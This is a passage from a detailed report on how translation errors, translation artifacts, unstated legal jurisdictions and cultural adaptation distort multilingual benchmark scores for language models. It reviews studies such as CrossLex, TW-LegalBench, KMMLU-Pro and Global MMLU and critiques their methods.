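| English | 97.6 | 99.6 | 94.4 | 97.2 |
| German | 93.6 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 93.6 |
| Japanese | 92.0 | 100.0 | 81.2 | 87.6 |
| Swahili | 94.4 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| Thai | 95.6 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 89.6 |

The gap between English and the other languages practically disappears for Gemini, but much of it remains for Gemma. Gemma's Swahili score is still 12 points below its English score. Its Thai score is further behind English than before, because Peter and colleagues also improved the English items, rewording 22 of them to remove ambiguities and one mistake.

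The way the researchers chose corrections favours strong models. If a new translation still didn't work, they retranslated the item or reworded the English original until the models could solve it. This removes mistranslations, but it would also remove a correct Telugu sentence that strong models happen to misunderstand. The German examples clearly show that many of the errors were real. However, the corrected test is poorly suited to measuring whether strong models still understand Telugu less well than English, because items that might have shown this were liable to be rewritten.

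### Traces of English

Translation can also make an item easier for a model. A translated item often keeps traces of its source, such as English word order or an idiom translated word for word, and these may help a model trained mostly on English. Such traces are one kind of translation artifact. Other kinds make an item harder, and whether an artifact helps or hurts can depend on the model.

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) shows how translation can weaken a cue that models use in XNLI. In this test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on English pairs learn that the second sentence usually follows if it shares many words with the first, as in "The shop closed early" and "The shop closed". However, professional translators translated the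 two sentences of each XNLI pair independently. If they translate "shop" as "tienda" in one Spanish sentence and "comercio" in the other, both translations are correct but the sentences share fewer words.

A model that relies on overlap will then predict "follows" too rarely. The correct answer is "follows" for one third of the pairs. The multilingual model XLM-R, trained on the original English pairs, predicted it 32.4% of the time in English but only 27.0% on average in the translated languages.

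Artetxe and colleagues then translated the English training pairs into Finnish and back, one sentence at a time, so that the two sentences in each pair shared fewer words, as in the translated test. XLM-R's average score rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. To check that translation was the reason, they had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish, which professionals then translated into English. Training on back-translated text raised the score of RoBERTa, an English-only model, from 78.7% to 80.5% on the translated pairs, but gave XLM-R no clear gain on the original Spanish. They concluded that XNLI scores had exaggerated how much ability models lose outside English, because part of the drop came from switching from original to translated text.

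In this case the artifact lowered the scores of models trained on original English. It lowered scores less for models trained on translated text, which contained the same artifact. *Gold vs. Translation* cites Park and colleagues (2024) for the stronger claim that such models adapt to translation artifacts and score too high on tests that share them. The XNLI figures may not apply to today's large models, which don't depend on one set of labelled sentence pairs.

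*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models of 26 to 57 billion parameters on items from XNLI and Belebele, a reading comprehension test. The models saw the same items in English, in the test's own human translation and in a new translation by a language model. In all 23 combinations of test and language, they did better on the language model's translation than on the human one, significantly so in 12. On Belebele the average rose from 94.1% to 97.7%, close to the 98.8% in English, and on XNLI it rose from 81.2% to 87.1%. In Tamil, the gap with English on Belebele shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. A developer who has a language model translate an English test may therefore report a smaller gap than human translations would show.

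Du and colleagues think the language model's translations are easier because they stay closer to the English. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. The human translations may contain more errors. Or the language model may have translated both sentences of an XNLI pair with the same words, which would restore the overlap that the human translators lost. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need translations that are equally accurate but differ in how closely they follow the English.

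### Four attempts to measure the effect in Chinese

Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of English traces, which they call the "translation tax", in Chinese. They start from the score a model would get if the same items had been written in natural Chinese:

translated score − natural score = gain from English traces + effect of errors

The effect of errors is normally negative, so the two terms can cancel out. Nobody can observe the natural score directly because the items exist only in translation, so Lin and colleagues estimated it in four indirect ways, each holding something different fixed. They chose items from MMMLU and Belebele, but only the first estimate covers both tests.

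| Method | What it compares | What it holds fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Original English items and English versions that have gone through Chinese and back | Model, source item, English as the test language | Original higher by 2.2 points |
| Ratings | How visible the English is in an item, and the item's back-translation gap | Nothing: it looks for a correlation across items | No clear relation |
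| Native exam | Translated MMMLU items and Chinese items from INCLUDE | Model, Chinese as the test language | Close to zero for three models; −7.8, −12.5 and +4.0 points for three others |
| Rewriting | Translated items and the same items in more natural Chinese | Model, language, content, options and answer | Rewritten version higher by 2.5 points overall; +10.3 on "high-residue" items, −1.5 on "low-residue" items |

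The first estimate is +2.2 percentage points (0.022 as a proportion), with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.4 points. The interval includes zero when GPT-5.4-mini, which often returned no readable answer, is excluded. More fundamentally, translating an item into Chinese and back also introduces ordinary translation errors and clumsy English, so the 2.2 points may reflect these instead of any lost cues.

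The ratings add very little. Lin and colleagues planned to use at least two bilingual people as raters but ran only a trial with one language model. It produced complete ratings for 26 items, 25 of which had no gap to explain.

The comparison with INCLUDE gave the largest differences. DeepSeek and Qwen-max, two of the three models from Chinese developers, did much better on native Chinese exams than on translated MMMLU, while three OpenAI models scored about the same on both. This fits the idea that traces of English in translated questions help models trained mainly on English. But the two exams also differ in subjects and difficulty, and Chinese models may know more of the material on Chinese exams. GLM-4.5, the third Chinese model, scored higher on the translated items, though that difference could be due to chance.

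Only the rewriting keeps the content of the item fixed. DeepSeek's model rewrote 119 translated items in more natural Chinese without changing the meaning, and GPT-4o checked the results. Scores rose by 2.5 points overall, which could easily be chance, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. They rose by 10.3 points on the items with supposedly strong traces of English, but fell by 1.5 points on those with weak ones. The 10.3-point gain has the wrong sign for a translation tax, because removing English traces should have lowered the scores if those traces had been inflating them. Taken at face value, the gain means that stilted Chinese had been lowering the models' scores.

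The comparison between "high-residue" and "low-residue" items probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because Lin and colleagues sorted the items by model results rather than by looking at the Chinese. The high-residue items were those that all three OpenAI models had solved in English and at least one had failed in Chinese. The low-residue items were those that all three had solved in both languages. These models therefore had room to improve only on the high-residue items, and any change on the low-residue items had to be a decline.

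Scores can shift after a rewrite simply because of how the items were selected, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose three models each have a 90% chance of solving any item, independently of one another and of how the item is worded. On the items that at least one model got wrong, their average score is about 63%. If those items are reworded and asked again, the average returns to 90%, a gain of 27 points even though the rewording had no effect. On the items that all three solved, the average falls from 100% to 90%. Real models answer more consistently than this, so the shifts would be smaller, but they would go in the directions that Lin and colleagues found.

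The rewriting may still have had an effect. The main result covers five models, two of which, DeepSeek and Qwen-max, were not used to sort the items into the two groups. Their results alone would be a fairer test, though not a perfect one, since models tend to fail the same items. A better test would have people rate the Chinese text before any model sees it, and would ask the unchanged items a second time as a control. Two people checked 50 of the rewrites and both accepted 46. On those 46, the overall gain shrank to 0.9 points. The gain on "high-residue" items remained large, at 12.5 points, but it comes from at most 13 items and has the same selection problem.

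### Why there is no single correction

A developer with a translated MMLU score of 70% can't safely add four points for translation errors or subtract a few for traces of English. The four-point figure comes from DeepL's translations and eight particular models. If a language model translated the exam, Du and colleagues' results suggest that the score may already be too high compared with a human translation. Errors and traces of English can also occur in the same item, and nobody has yet convincingly measured the two separately.

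The right adjustment also depends on how good the model is. Suppose 5% of the items in a four-option test have become unanswerable, so every model has to guess. A model that would have solved 95% of those items now gets 25% of them right and loses 3.5 points on the whole test. A model that would have solved 45% loses only one point. Adding the same number of points to both scores would therefore give the weaker model too much or the stronger one too little. The corrections to MGSM show the same tendency in Thai, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.4 points and Gemma 3 12B gained 1.6, although in German both gained 6.4.

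A test-maker could estimate how much to correct a model's score for translation errors. Bilingual experts would check a random sample of items, including ones the model got right, and repair any faulty translations. The model would then answer the old and repaired versions several times each, so that chance variation isn't mistaken for improvement. A different model or a new translation would need its own estimate.

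## What happens when a law question crosses into another legal system?

A perfectly translated law question can still end up with the wrong official answer, because the right answer depends on where the events take place. Exam writers often don't state the jurisdiction (the country, state or other territory whose law applies) because their own candidates already know it.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CROSSLEX*, give the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In California, she can choose to cancel the contract. In Germany, the contract needs the approval of her legal representative, normally a parent, before or after the purchase. In China, it may depend on whether her guardian ratifies it, which means approving it afterwards. A Californian exam might turn this into the following item:

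*A 16-year-old buys a paid online membership without telling her parents. What is the status of the contract?*

- A. It binds her as it would bind an adult.
- B. It is valid, but she can cancel it.
- C. It has no effect unless a parent approves it.
- D. It has no effect, and nobody can make it valid.

The official answer is B. In Germany or China it would probably be C, but that depends on facts the item leaves out. Under Germany's pocket-money rule, children aged 7 to 17 can use their pocket money to buy things suitable for their age, as Familienportal.NRW's *Pocket money* explains to parents. European Consumer Centre Germany's *Contracts with minors* has a sample letter for parents contesting a child's internet subscription because it cost far more than the child's pocket money. So if the membership is cheap, the German answer might be A. Under the National People's Congress' *Civil Code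 of the People's Republic of China* (2020), minors aged eight or over can act alone if the transaction suits their age and intelligence. A 16-year-old who lives mainly on her own earnings counts as an adult for this purpose.

The price does not affect the general rule in California. A minor can usually make a contract as an adult can, according to Justia's *Chapter 1. Capacity To Contract* (2010), but can cancel it before adulthood or within a reasonable time afterwards, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*. FindLaw lists an exception for necessities that a minor receives while no parent or guardian is able to provide for her, but an online membership would rarely qualify. The item therefore contains enough information for a Californian lawyer, but a German or Chinese lawyer would need more. Repairing it requires changing the official answer from B to C and either adding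 the price or stating who supports the girl.

### What a literal translation tests

If a translator puts the law question into German without changing the facts or the options, what the question tests depends on the jurisdiction it states.

| German version | Correct answer | Official answer | What the item tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that Californian law applies | B | B | Knowledge of Californian law, in German |
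| States no jurisdiction | B or C, depending on the law the reader assumes | B | Partly whether the model guesses that the exam is American |
| States that German law applies, with the old official answer | Probably C | B | Nothing useful, since knowledge of German law costs a mark |

The version that states Californian law is sound, but like the earlier item on US accounting, it is useful only for comparing one model's performance across languages.

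A translator can also accidentally remove the only sign of which country's law applies. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Taiwanese legal exams, describes a question about a widower with two sons. He gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a shop, then dies and leaves NT$3 million. How much does the student inherit? Taiwanese law treats the money for the shop as an advance on the inheritance, but not the money for the studies. The sons therefore divide NT$4.5 million, and the student gets NT$2.25 million. All 13 models got this wrong, and 11 chose NT$1.5 million, an equal split of the cash. Only the currency indicates that Taiwanese law applies, so if a translator localised the question by changing the currency to euros, the question would no longer support the official answer.

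### Which country's law does a model assume?

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when a prompt doesn't specify the jurisdiction. They wrote 60 short prompts, each in English and Chinese, on subjects such as taxes, labour protections and freedom of expression, without naming any country, statute or agency. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered every prompt under three conditions: with no added instructions, with a request for a direct and concise answer, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers by whether they relied on US rules, Chinese rules, another country's rules, several countries' rules or general principles. A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

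When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed US law and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law. With no added instructions, the figures were about 24% and 51%. Requiring one answer therefore mattered mainly in English, where the models had otherwise tended to compare several countries or keep to general principles. Most of the answers to Chinese prompts that didn't assume Chinese law were general.

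The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's country. All seven models assumed US law more often in English and Chinese law more often in Chinese. When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese developers' models chose US law more often than the American developers' models did (81.1% against 69.6%). Wang and Suresh can't tell whether this comes from the training data, the wording of the translations or hidden instructions that some companies add to their models. Whatever the cause, translating an exam question can change the law a model applies to it.

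A multiple-choice item also demands a single answer, so the last condition is the closest to an exam. Suppose a model knows American and Chinese law equally well, and an American exam has items that leave the jurisdiction unstated. If it behaved like the models in the audit, it would apply Chinese law to about 53% of these items in Chinese and lose a mark wherever Chinese law gives a different answer. In English it would apply the law of some country other than the US to about 17%. If such items make up 5% of the exam, and the other country's law always gives a different answer, the losses are

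Chinese: 0.05 × 53 ≈ 2.7 points

English: 0.05 × 17 ≈ 0.8 points

The model would score almost two points lower in Chinese even though its legal knowledge and comprehension were equally good in both languages. Real exams could show a larger or smaller effect because the audit used bare topics such as "Legal protections against discrimination", while exam items include answer options that may reveal the country. If one option mentions the "Fifth Amendment", a model could reasonably infer that the question is about the United States, even when it is written in Chinese.

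The same problem can occur in the opposite direction. If researchers translate a Chinese exam into English and the questions don't mention China, models may well answer under US law. INCLUDE-2.0 found that Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on local facts in the original languages than in English. Answering under the wrong country's law could explain part of that gap, at least for legal questions whose English version doesn't name the country.

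### Terms without an equivalent

Stating the jurisdiction doesn't help if the translation gets the legal terms wrong. In California, the girl's contract is "voidable", which means that it is valid until she cancels it. In Germany, it is "schwebend unwirksam", roughly "provisionally without effect", which means that it never takes effect unless her parent approves it. A translator might confuse the two terms because both describe a contract whose fate is still open. Using the German term in option B would turn it into a version of option C.

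Even careful translators choose different words for the same rule. The University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, an English version of the German Civil Code, gives a minor "limited legal competence" and requires a parent's consent for most "declarations of will". In LawEuro's *Title 1. Capacity to contract*, the same provisions use "limited capacity to contract" and "declaration of intent". Both translations are defensible, but an English reader of the first could take "competence" to mean mental ability and "will" to mean a document that leaves property to heirs. A model that gets a question with this wording wrong in English may still know the German rule.

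Chen and colleagues looked for such effects by translating their collection's 2,727 multiple-choice questions from 2024 into English and Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate, with an official list of legal terms for the English. GPT-4o's average score hardly changed, but its results on individual statutes did. In English it did better on questions about the law that makes public servants declare their property. Chen and colleagues point out that this law borrows heavily from American ethics legislation, so its terms have exact English counterparts. GPT-4o did worse in English on taxes, border control and other areas where the answer is often a threshold specific to Taiwan.

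In Simplified Chinese, the translator tended to replace formal terms with everyday ones. Scores rose on the Estate and Gift Tax Act but fell on regulations with specialised Taiwanese vocabulary. The changes in wording could plausibly explain both results, but Chen and colleagues proposed this after seeing the scores, and for only one model. Most of the statutes in the collection appear in fewer than five questions over five years, so many of the differences between statutes could be due to chance, although the stable average would have hidden any real ones.

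### Comparing cases and applying a code

Candidates for a law exam also learn a way of reasoning. In common-law systems, such as those of the United States and England, judges rely heavily on earlier decisions. In civil-law systems, such as those of Germany and Taiwan, they start from a written code. Chen and colleagues argue that exams differ in the same way. MMLU's questions on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) describe an incident and ask for the likely outcome, which candidates work out by comparing the incident with earlier cases. The answer to a Taiwanese question more often depends on the exact wording of a statute, and sometimes on how the legislature has amended it.

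The online membership can illustrate both. Under the German code, the girl needs no consent if she gains "merely a legal advantage", so a German exam might ask whether she does. She doesn't, because she has to pay. A Californian exam might ask whether a right that courts developed for ordinary contracts extends to a one-click purchase. Faegre Drinker's *Does California's Right for Minors to Disaffirm "Contracts" Apply to Online Purchases?* (2024) introduces an article by one of the law firm's partners on this right and everyday retail purchases, and traces the right to a doctrine that the state's supreme court recognised in 1864.

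That history also shows the limits of the contrast, because California wrote the rule into a statute long ago. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) stress in *LEXAM* that lawyers in both traditions identify the legal issue, find the rule and apply it to the facts. A translated American exam can therefore test some legal reasoning that is useful in Germany. But it will have few questions on the wording of a code and many on lines of cases that a German lawyer never uses. Replacing American rules with German ones item by item wouldn't change that balance.

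Fan and colleagues avoided translation because they feared it would shift the meaning of legal texts. Their collection has 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, and the questions in the two languages come from different exams. Models did worse in German than in English, and worse on Swiss law than on international or general legal questions. If most exams on Swiss law are in German, as seems likely, the two differences could largely be the same result. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to a mixture of language and legal content, which they can't separate without parallel versions.

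Exams written for one legal system also cover matters that a translated American exam would not include. All 13 models failed 290 of the questions in the Taiwanese collection. These questions cover 149 statutes, including the act that organises the National Palace Museum and a law on farm rents. Candidates for the Taiwanese civil service have to know such laws, but a model could do very well on MMLU in Chinese without having encountered any of them.

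### The same facts under three laws

*CrossLex*, the source of the online membership, keeps the facts fixed and changes the law. Yang and colleagues chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law that arise in China, California and Germany alike. They matched the rules by function, not by wording: rules belong together if they deal with the same problem, even if the terms and outcomes differ. For each issue they prepared seven sets of facts, 385 in all, and a language model wrote questions from them, with a list of forbidden words to keep the facts from revealing a country. The finished test has 6,149 items of three kinds:

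- The item states one jurisdiction, and the model picks the right conclusion under its law.
- Each option gives a conclusion for all three jurisdictions, and the model picks the option in which all three are right.
- The model gets a pool of conclusions and has to match one to each jurisdiction.

In the membership case, a model doing the matching task would have to match "she can cancel it" to California and a conclusion about a parent's approval to Germany. The table gives the percentage of items that each of six of the models answered correctly. A matching item counts as correct only if all three matches are right.

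| Model | One jurisdiction stated | Three conclusions in one option | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often know the rules but fail to connect them to the right legal system. The scores with a stated jurisdiction suggest that naming the place in a translated law item is usually enough for a strong model to apply the right law. But these scores overstate how much law the models know, because Yang and colleagues kept an item only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited matching legal sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked each item. Requiring the models to agree removes bad questions,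 but also many good ones that are hard for models.

The matching scores are harder to interpret. The same filter applied to these items, so older models from OpenAI and Google had agreed on answers that their successors mostly got wrong. When GPT-5.6 failed an item, it also tended to get all three conclusions wrong. It matched 47.6% of the Chinese conclusions correctly, 46.6% of the Californian ones and 50.7% of the German ones, and it got all three right on 43.7% of items. If these figures cover the same items, it got none right on at least 42% of them. A model that confused German with Chinese law would often still get California right. And a model that scores 99.6% when asked about one jurisdiction at a time has nearly all the knowledge it needs for the matching. The instructions, or the way the program read the answers, may therefore explain part of GPT-5.6's low score.

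Llama 3.3's errors look more like real confusion. It matched 77.8% of the Californian conclusions correctly but only 42.4% of the Chinese ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.9%, so the task is feasible, but it made some mistakes even though it almost never fails when only one jurisdiction is involved.

A right answer doesn't prove that the model used the right law, either. In the membership item, C is the likely answer in both Germany and China, so a model that applied Chinese law to the German question would still get the mark. Yang and colleagues also asked for legal sources and compared them with those the reviewers had approved. GPT-5.6 chose the right option on 99.6% of the items with one stated jurisdiction, but its citations on those items scored only 60.0 out of 100. Some of the missing citations may be harmless, but the 99.6% doesn't measure how often the model could justify its answer.

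### Korean licensing exams and translated American law

In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared four models' scores on native Korean exams and a translated one. The native test, KMMLU-Pro, has 2,822 questions from the official exams for 14 Korean professions, including lawyers, accountants, pharmacists and physicians. The translated test was the related subjects in the Korean version of OpenAI's MMMLU. Scores on the two tests were fairly close in medicine but much further apart in law. They conclude that translated questions about American law can't replace a test of Korean law.

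That conclusion is surely right, but the size of the gap doesn't measure the effect of the legal system. Both sets of questions are in Korean, while three other things change together:

- *The law.* MMMLU's professional law questions follow American standards, and the licensing exams test Korean law.
- *The difficulty.* The Korean exams decide who may practise a profession. The translated law set also includes general subjects such as jurisprudence, the theory of law, which may be easier.
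- *The format.* Questions from different exams can vary in length, style and number of options.

The format alone can have a large effect on scores. When Fan and colleagues gave models the same Swiss questions with different numbers of answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32. Hong and colleagues found that some models did better on the Korean exams with English instructions.

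The small gap in medicine fits the idea that medical knowledge applies across countries more than legal knowledge does. But KMMLU-Pro's medical group differs considerably in content from an American medical exam, since 532 of its 1,205 questions come from the exams for doctors of traditional Korean medicine and for herbal pharmacists. If Hong and colleagues used the whole group, the similar averages on the two medical tests may partly be a coincidence.

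A result from within the Korean exams is more convincing. Most of them require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject to pass. Three models, o3-mini, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam but failed it because they scored too low in the law section. The language, profession and exam are the same across sections, so they can't explain the gap between law and the other subjects. The law questions may be harder, but a model that does so well on the rest of the exam can clearly read Korean questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well pass.

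Hong and colleagues also list the closest American equivalent of each Korean licence. They describe the certified public accountant as an exact equivalent, yet no model passed the Korean accountancy exam. They find no direct equivalent for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents. A test-maker who wanted an American counterpart to the scriveners' exam would have to choose between paralegals, document assistants and notaries, none of whom does quite the same job.

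### One country's law in two languages

Researchers can measure the effect of language by keeping the law fixed and changing only the language. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, though they mainly studied how further training on legal text affects models. They gave six small models 199 questions from the 2022 and 2023 exams for lawyers in Bangladesh, both in the original Bangla and in a machine translation into English. The official answers follow Bangladeshi law in both languages.

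All six models did better in English than in Bangla. When the prompt included five sections of law chosen by a search program, Qwen3.5-4B answered 67.8% of questions correctly in English and 55.8% in Bangla. Mahadi and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if the model picks the right option in each of the four positions it can take on the list. By that measure, Qwen3.5-4B scored 50.8% in English and 28.6% in Bangla. Without any legal text, it scored 28.1% and 9.5%, so better search results in English can't be the only reason for the gap.

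The models did better in English even though the English version had two disadvantages. It was the translation, and an English question that doesn't name the country may lead a model to think of US law. The models' weakness in Bangla apparently outweighed both. This doesn't show that English is generally the better language for asking about local law, because the models may have read these statutes mostly in English. The six statutes behind the exam date from 1860 to 1908, and the official website that Mahadi and colleagues used provides them in English. A German exam on the German Civil Code could easily give the opposite result.

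No legal expert reviewed the translation, so it is also less certain than the design requires. Mahadi and colleagues had two language models check it, and tested them by planting 16 clear errors in the answer options. The weaker checker caught only three. The stronger one also flagged 29 pairs with no planted errors, some of which may contain real mistakes. When they removed the suspicious items, the English results changed by at most 2.1 points, so a few undetected errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points. Errors would also more likely have lowered the English scores than raised them.

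In a further experiment, Mahadi and colleagues wrote 150 new questions, half in Bangla and half in English, and supplied each with the section of law that decides it and four other sections from the same act. The legal text raised the scores of five of the six models by 12 to 21 points in English and by 13 to 21 points in Bangla. Even these small models could use a statute about equally well in either language when the exam provided it.

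### What can be done with the item?

The simplest remedy is to state the jurisdiction. Adding "under Californian law" to the membership item keeps the facts, the options and the official answer the same, so results can still be compared between languages. The English version needs the same words, or the translation will contain information that the original lacks. "Under US law" would often be too vague, because minors can cancel contracts in every state but the details vary. Some items also need a date. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models kept applying old versions of Chinese criminal law after the legislature had changed it.

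A test-maker can also print the rule in the item. The correct answer then no longer depends on what the reader assumes, but the item tests the ability to apply a supplied rule instead of knowledge of the law. That is a large change for an exam like MMLU, which is supposed to measure knowledge.

A functional equivalent keeps the legal problem but not the same answer. In a German version, the 16-year-old would still buy a membership, but the item would state a price well above her pocket money, and the official answer would be C. This version would be useful to German readers, but a German lawyer would have to write it. Its difficulty may also differ from that of the original, because the candidate also has to rule out the pocket-money rule. A lower score in German could reflect the language, the law or the extra step. *CrossLex* shows that equivalents exist for 55 issues, but Yang and colleagues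 picked those issues because they had counterparts, and many other American law questions may have none.

If a law question has no counterpart in the other legal system, the test-maker can replace it with one from a local exam. For example, a question about German court procedure might replace one about the American rules for choosing a jury. The exam keeps the same number of law questions, and a local lawyer would recognise them. But the new question has no English match, so the test-maker can't use it to compare a model's performance in the two languages.

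Dropping the law question keeps the remaining pairs comparable if it is also dropped from the English version. Otherwise, the two averages cover different subjects. Dropping law questions also narrows what the exam measures. They make up about an eighth of MMLU, and a version without them would not test for the kind of weakness that made three models fail the Korean pharmacists' exam.

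## When should a question be adapted or replaced instead of translated?

A test-maker who translates an American problem about the price of apples into Turkish can keep the dollars and pounds or change them to lira and kilograms. Keeping them makes the Turkish question match the English one, but the setting will be unfamiliar to most Turkish readers. If the test-maker changes them, the question suits Turkey, but the arithmetic may become easier or harder. The official answer to a law question often depends on the place, but in mathematics it usually doesn't, so the test-maker has to decide whether the foreign setting matters.

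### One problem, step by step

*Emma buys 5 pounds of apples at $1.50 a pound and pays with a $10 bill. How much change does she get?*

The table shows what happens as a test-maker adapts this problem for Turkey, at an assumed rate of 40 lira to the dollar.

| Version | Apples and price | Payment | Answer | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 5 pounds at $1.50 | $10 | $2.50 | Only the language differs |
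| Emma becomes Elif | 5 pounds at $1.50 | $10 | $2.50 | Same arithmetic |
| Dollars become lira | 5 pounds at 1.50 lira | 10 lira | 2.50 lira | Same arithmetic, absurdly low price |
| Pounds become kilograms | 5 kg at 1.50 lira | 10 lira | 2.50 lira | Same arithmetic, more than twice as many apples |
| Exact conversion instead | 2.27 kg at 132.28 lira | 400 lira | 99.72 lira | Harder arithmetic; without rounding, the answer would be 100 |
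| Round local numbers instead | 3 kg at 60 lira | 200 lira | 20 lira | Easier arithmetic, no decimals |

Every version requires one multiplication and one subtraction, but few people would call the last two equally difficult. The number format can also matter, because Turkish uses a decimal comma. A scoring program that doesn't account for this could read a correct answer of "2,50" as 250.

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), native speakers adapted the currencies, units, cultural references and numerals of 100 school arithmetic problems in 15 languages. The paper accepts such changes as long as the reasoning and the operations stay the same. Each problem is a template with slots for names and numbers, and the researchers drew 20 versions of each, so a single awkward number has less influence on a score. The rule still doesn't guarantee equal difficulty,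 since 3 × 60 and 5 × 1.50 are the same operation but the decimal may make the second harder.

*PISA-Bench* (2025), a test for models that read images as well as text, instructs the translating model not to convert units or even change 3.5 to 3,5, because the text has to match English labels in the pictures.

Changing the currency has a much larger effect when a question asks for a fact. According to *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B did 57 points worse on Turkish questions about fiscal data when the answer had to be in lira instead of dollars. A model that has learned the figure in dollars must also recall the exchange rate and multiply, so the adapted question tests more than the original did.

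### Does a local setting make arithmetic harder for models?

Several researchers have changed the setting of GSM8K problems while keeping the numbers. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) adapted 1,198 of them to Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. All versions stayed in English, so language couldn't explain any difference. Each of 14 models tried every problem three times and got credit only if all three answers were right. The largest drop was 5.9 points, for Llama 3.1-8B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost as little as 0.3.

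*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) made similar versions for India, China, Japan, Korea and a group of African countries. Llama 3.1-8B lost 13 points on the African version. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better on the African, Chinese and Japanese versions than on the American one, so the effect depends on the model.

Some of the lost points may come from the adaptations themselves. In one of Karim and colleagues' Pakistani problems, two people sell boxes of "Sai bhaji", a spinach and lentil dish, door to door, where the original had chocolate bars. Others replace "wife" with "jija", which means a sister's husband. The researchers blame the resulting errors on unfamiliar family terms, but the model may have been solving a different problem. They also report that some models treated 0.1 Haitian gourde as 1 gourde but handled 0.1 dollars correctly. They suspect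 this is because Haitian prices rarely have decimals. If so, the errors come from combining a local currency with American numbers, as with the 1.50-lira apples.

An error reported by Tomar and colleagues is also hard to attribute to culture. In the original American problem, Jim watches television for two hours, then reads for half as long, and does this three times a week. Mixtral 8x7B solved that problem but failed all five adapted versions, each time counting the routine once a week instead of three times. Five different names are unlikely to cause the same error, so the rewriting may have changed something else.

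Models may also have seen the original GSM8K problems in training, in which case almost any rewording could lower their scores. A version with different American names and foods would show how much of the drop comes from rewording alone.

*Bridging the Culture Gap* (Azime, Belay and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 languages, most of them African. The researchers replaced names, organisations and currencies in human translations of MGSM, again without changing the numbers. In one Swahili problem, a debt of $100 became a debt of 100 shillings, which is worth less than a dollar. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by up to 9%. But when the researchers put the same local names and currencies into the English problems, GPT-4o-mini did better than on the originals, so unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation. The wording may also have played a part, because people wrote the original translations and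 Google's Gemini wrote the localised versions.

Their English version with local content is a useful control. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| | American content | Turkish content |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 90% | 86% |
| In Turkish | 80% | 75% |

A test-maker who adapts only the Turkish exam sees a gap of 15 points, from 90% to 75%. Testing all four versions shows that switching the language to Turkish lowers the score by 10 or 11 points and switching to Turkish content lowers it by 4 or 5. This control takes little extra work, because the test-maker only has to write the adapted problems in English as well.

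### Which questions depend on a place or culture?

In a large exam, someone first has to find the questions that might need adapting. For Global MMLU, Singh and colleagues used 200 professional and volunteer annotators, with at least three for each question. They labelled a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators said it needed the same kind of knowledge (cultural, regional or dialect), and "culturally agnostic" otherwise.

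Under this rule, 792 of the 2,850 sampled questions (28%) counted as sensitive. They include every sampled question on world religions and "moral scenarios", and more than 80% of those on philosophy, US history, and government and politics. Twelve of the 57 subjects had no sensitive questions in the sample. Among questions that needed knowledge of one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three quarters of those that named a Western country were about the United States. A small detail can contribute to a question being labelled sensitive. Singh and colleagues treat the moral scenarios as sensitive partly because their instructions mention moral standards in the US.

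Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on all the annotated questions and compared that ranking with the ones from the culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive questions alone. On the agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank, by a combined 3.7 places. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a combined 7.3 places. They conclude that cultural content distorts rankings.

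The comparison is biased towards that conclusion, however. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so model rankings on them were bound to resemble those on the full set. The sensitive set is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier, and more than half of it is humanities, so a model could rise just because it is good at humanities.

*Gold vs. Translation* compares equal numbers of the two kinds of question, about 740 of each in most languages. In English and five translations, 29 models ranked almost the same on both, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.94. At 0.91, only about 18 of the 406 pairs of models change order. But the models range from under half a billion to 123 billion parameters, so most pairs were unlikely to swap anyway. Rankings of closely matched models could still depend on the cultural content.

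### Do annotators agree?

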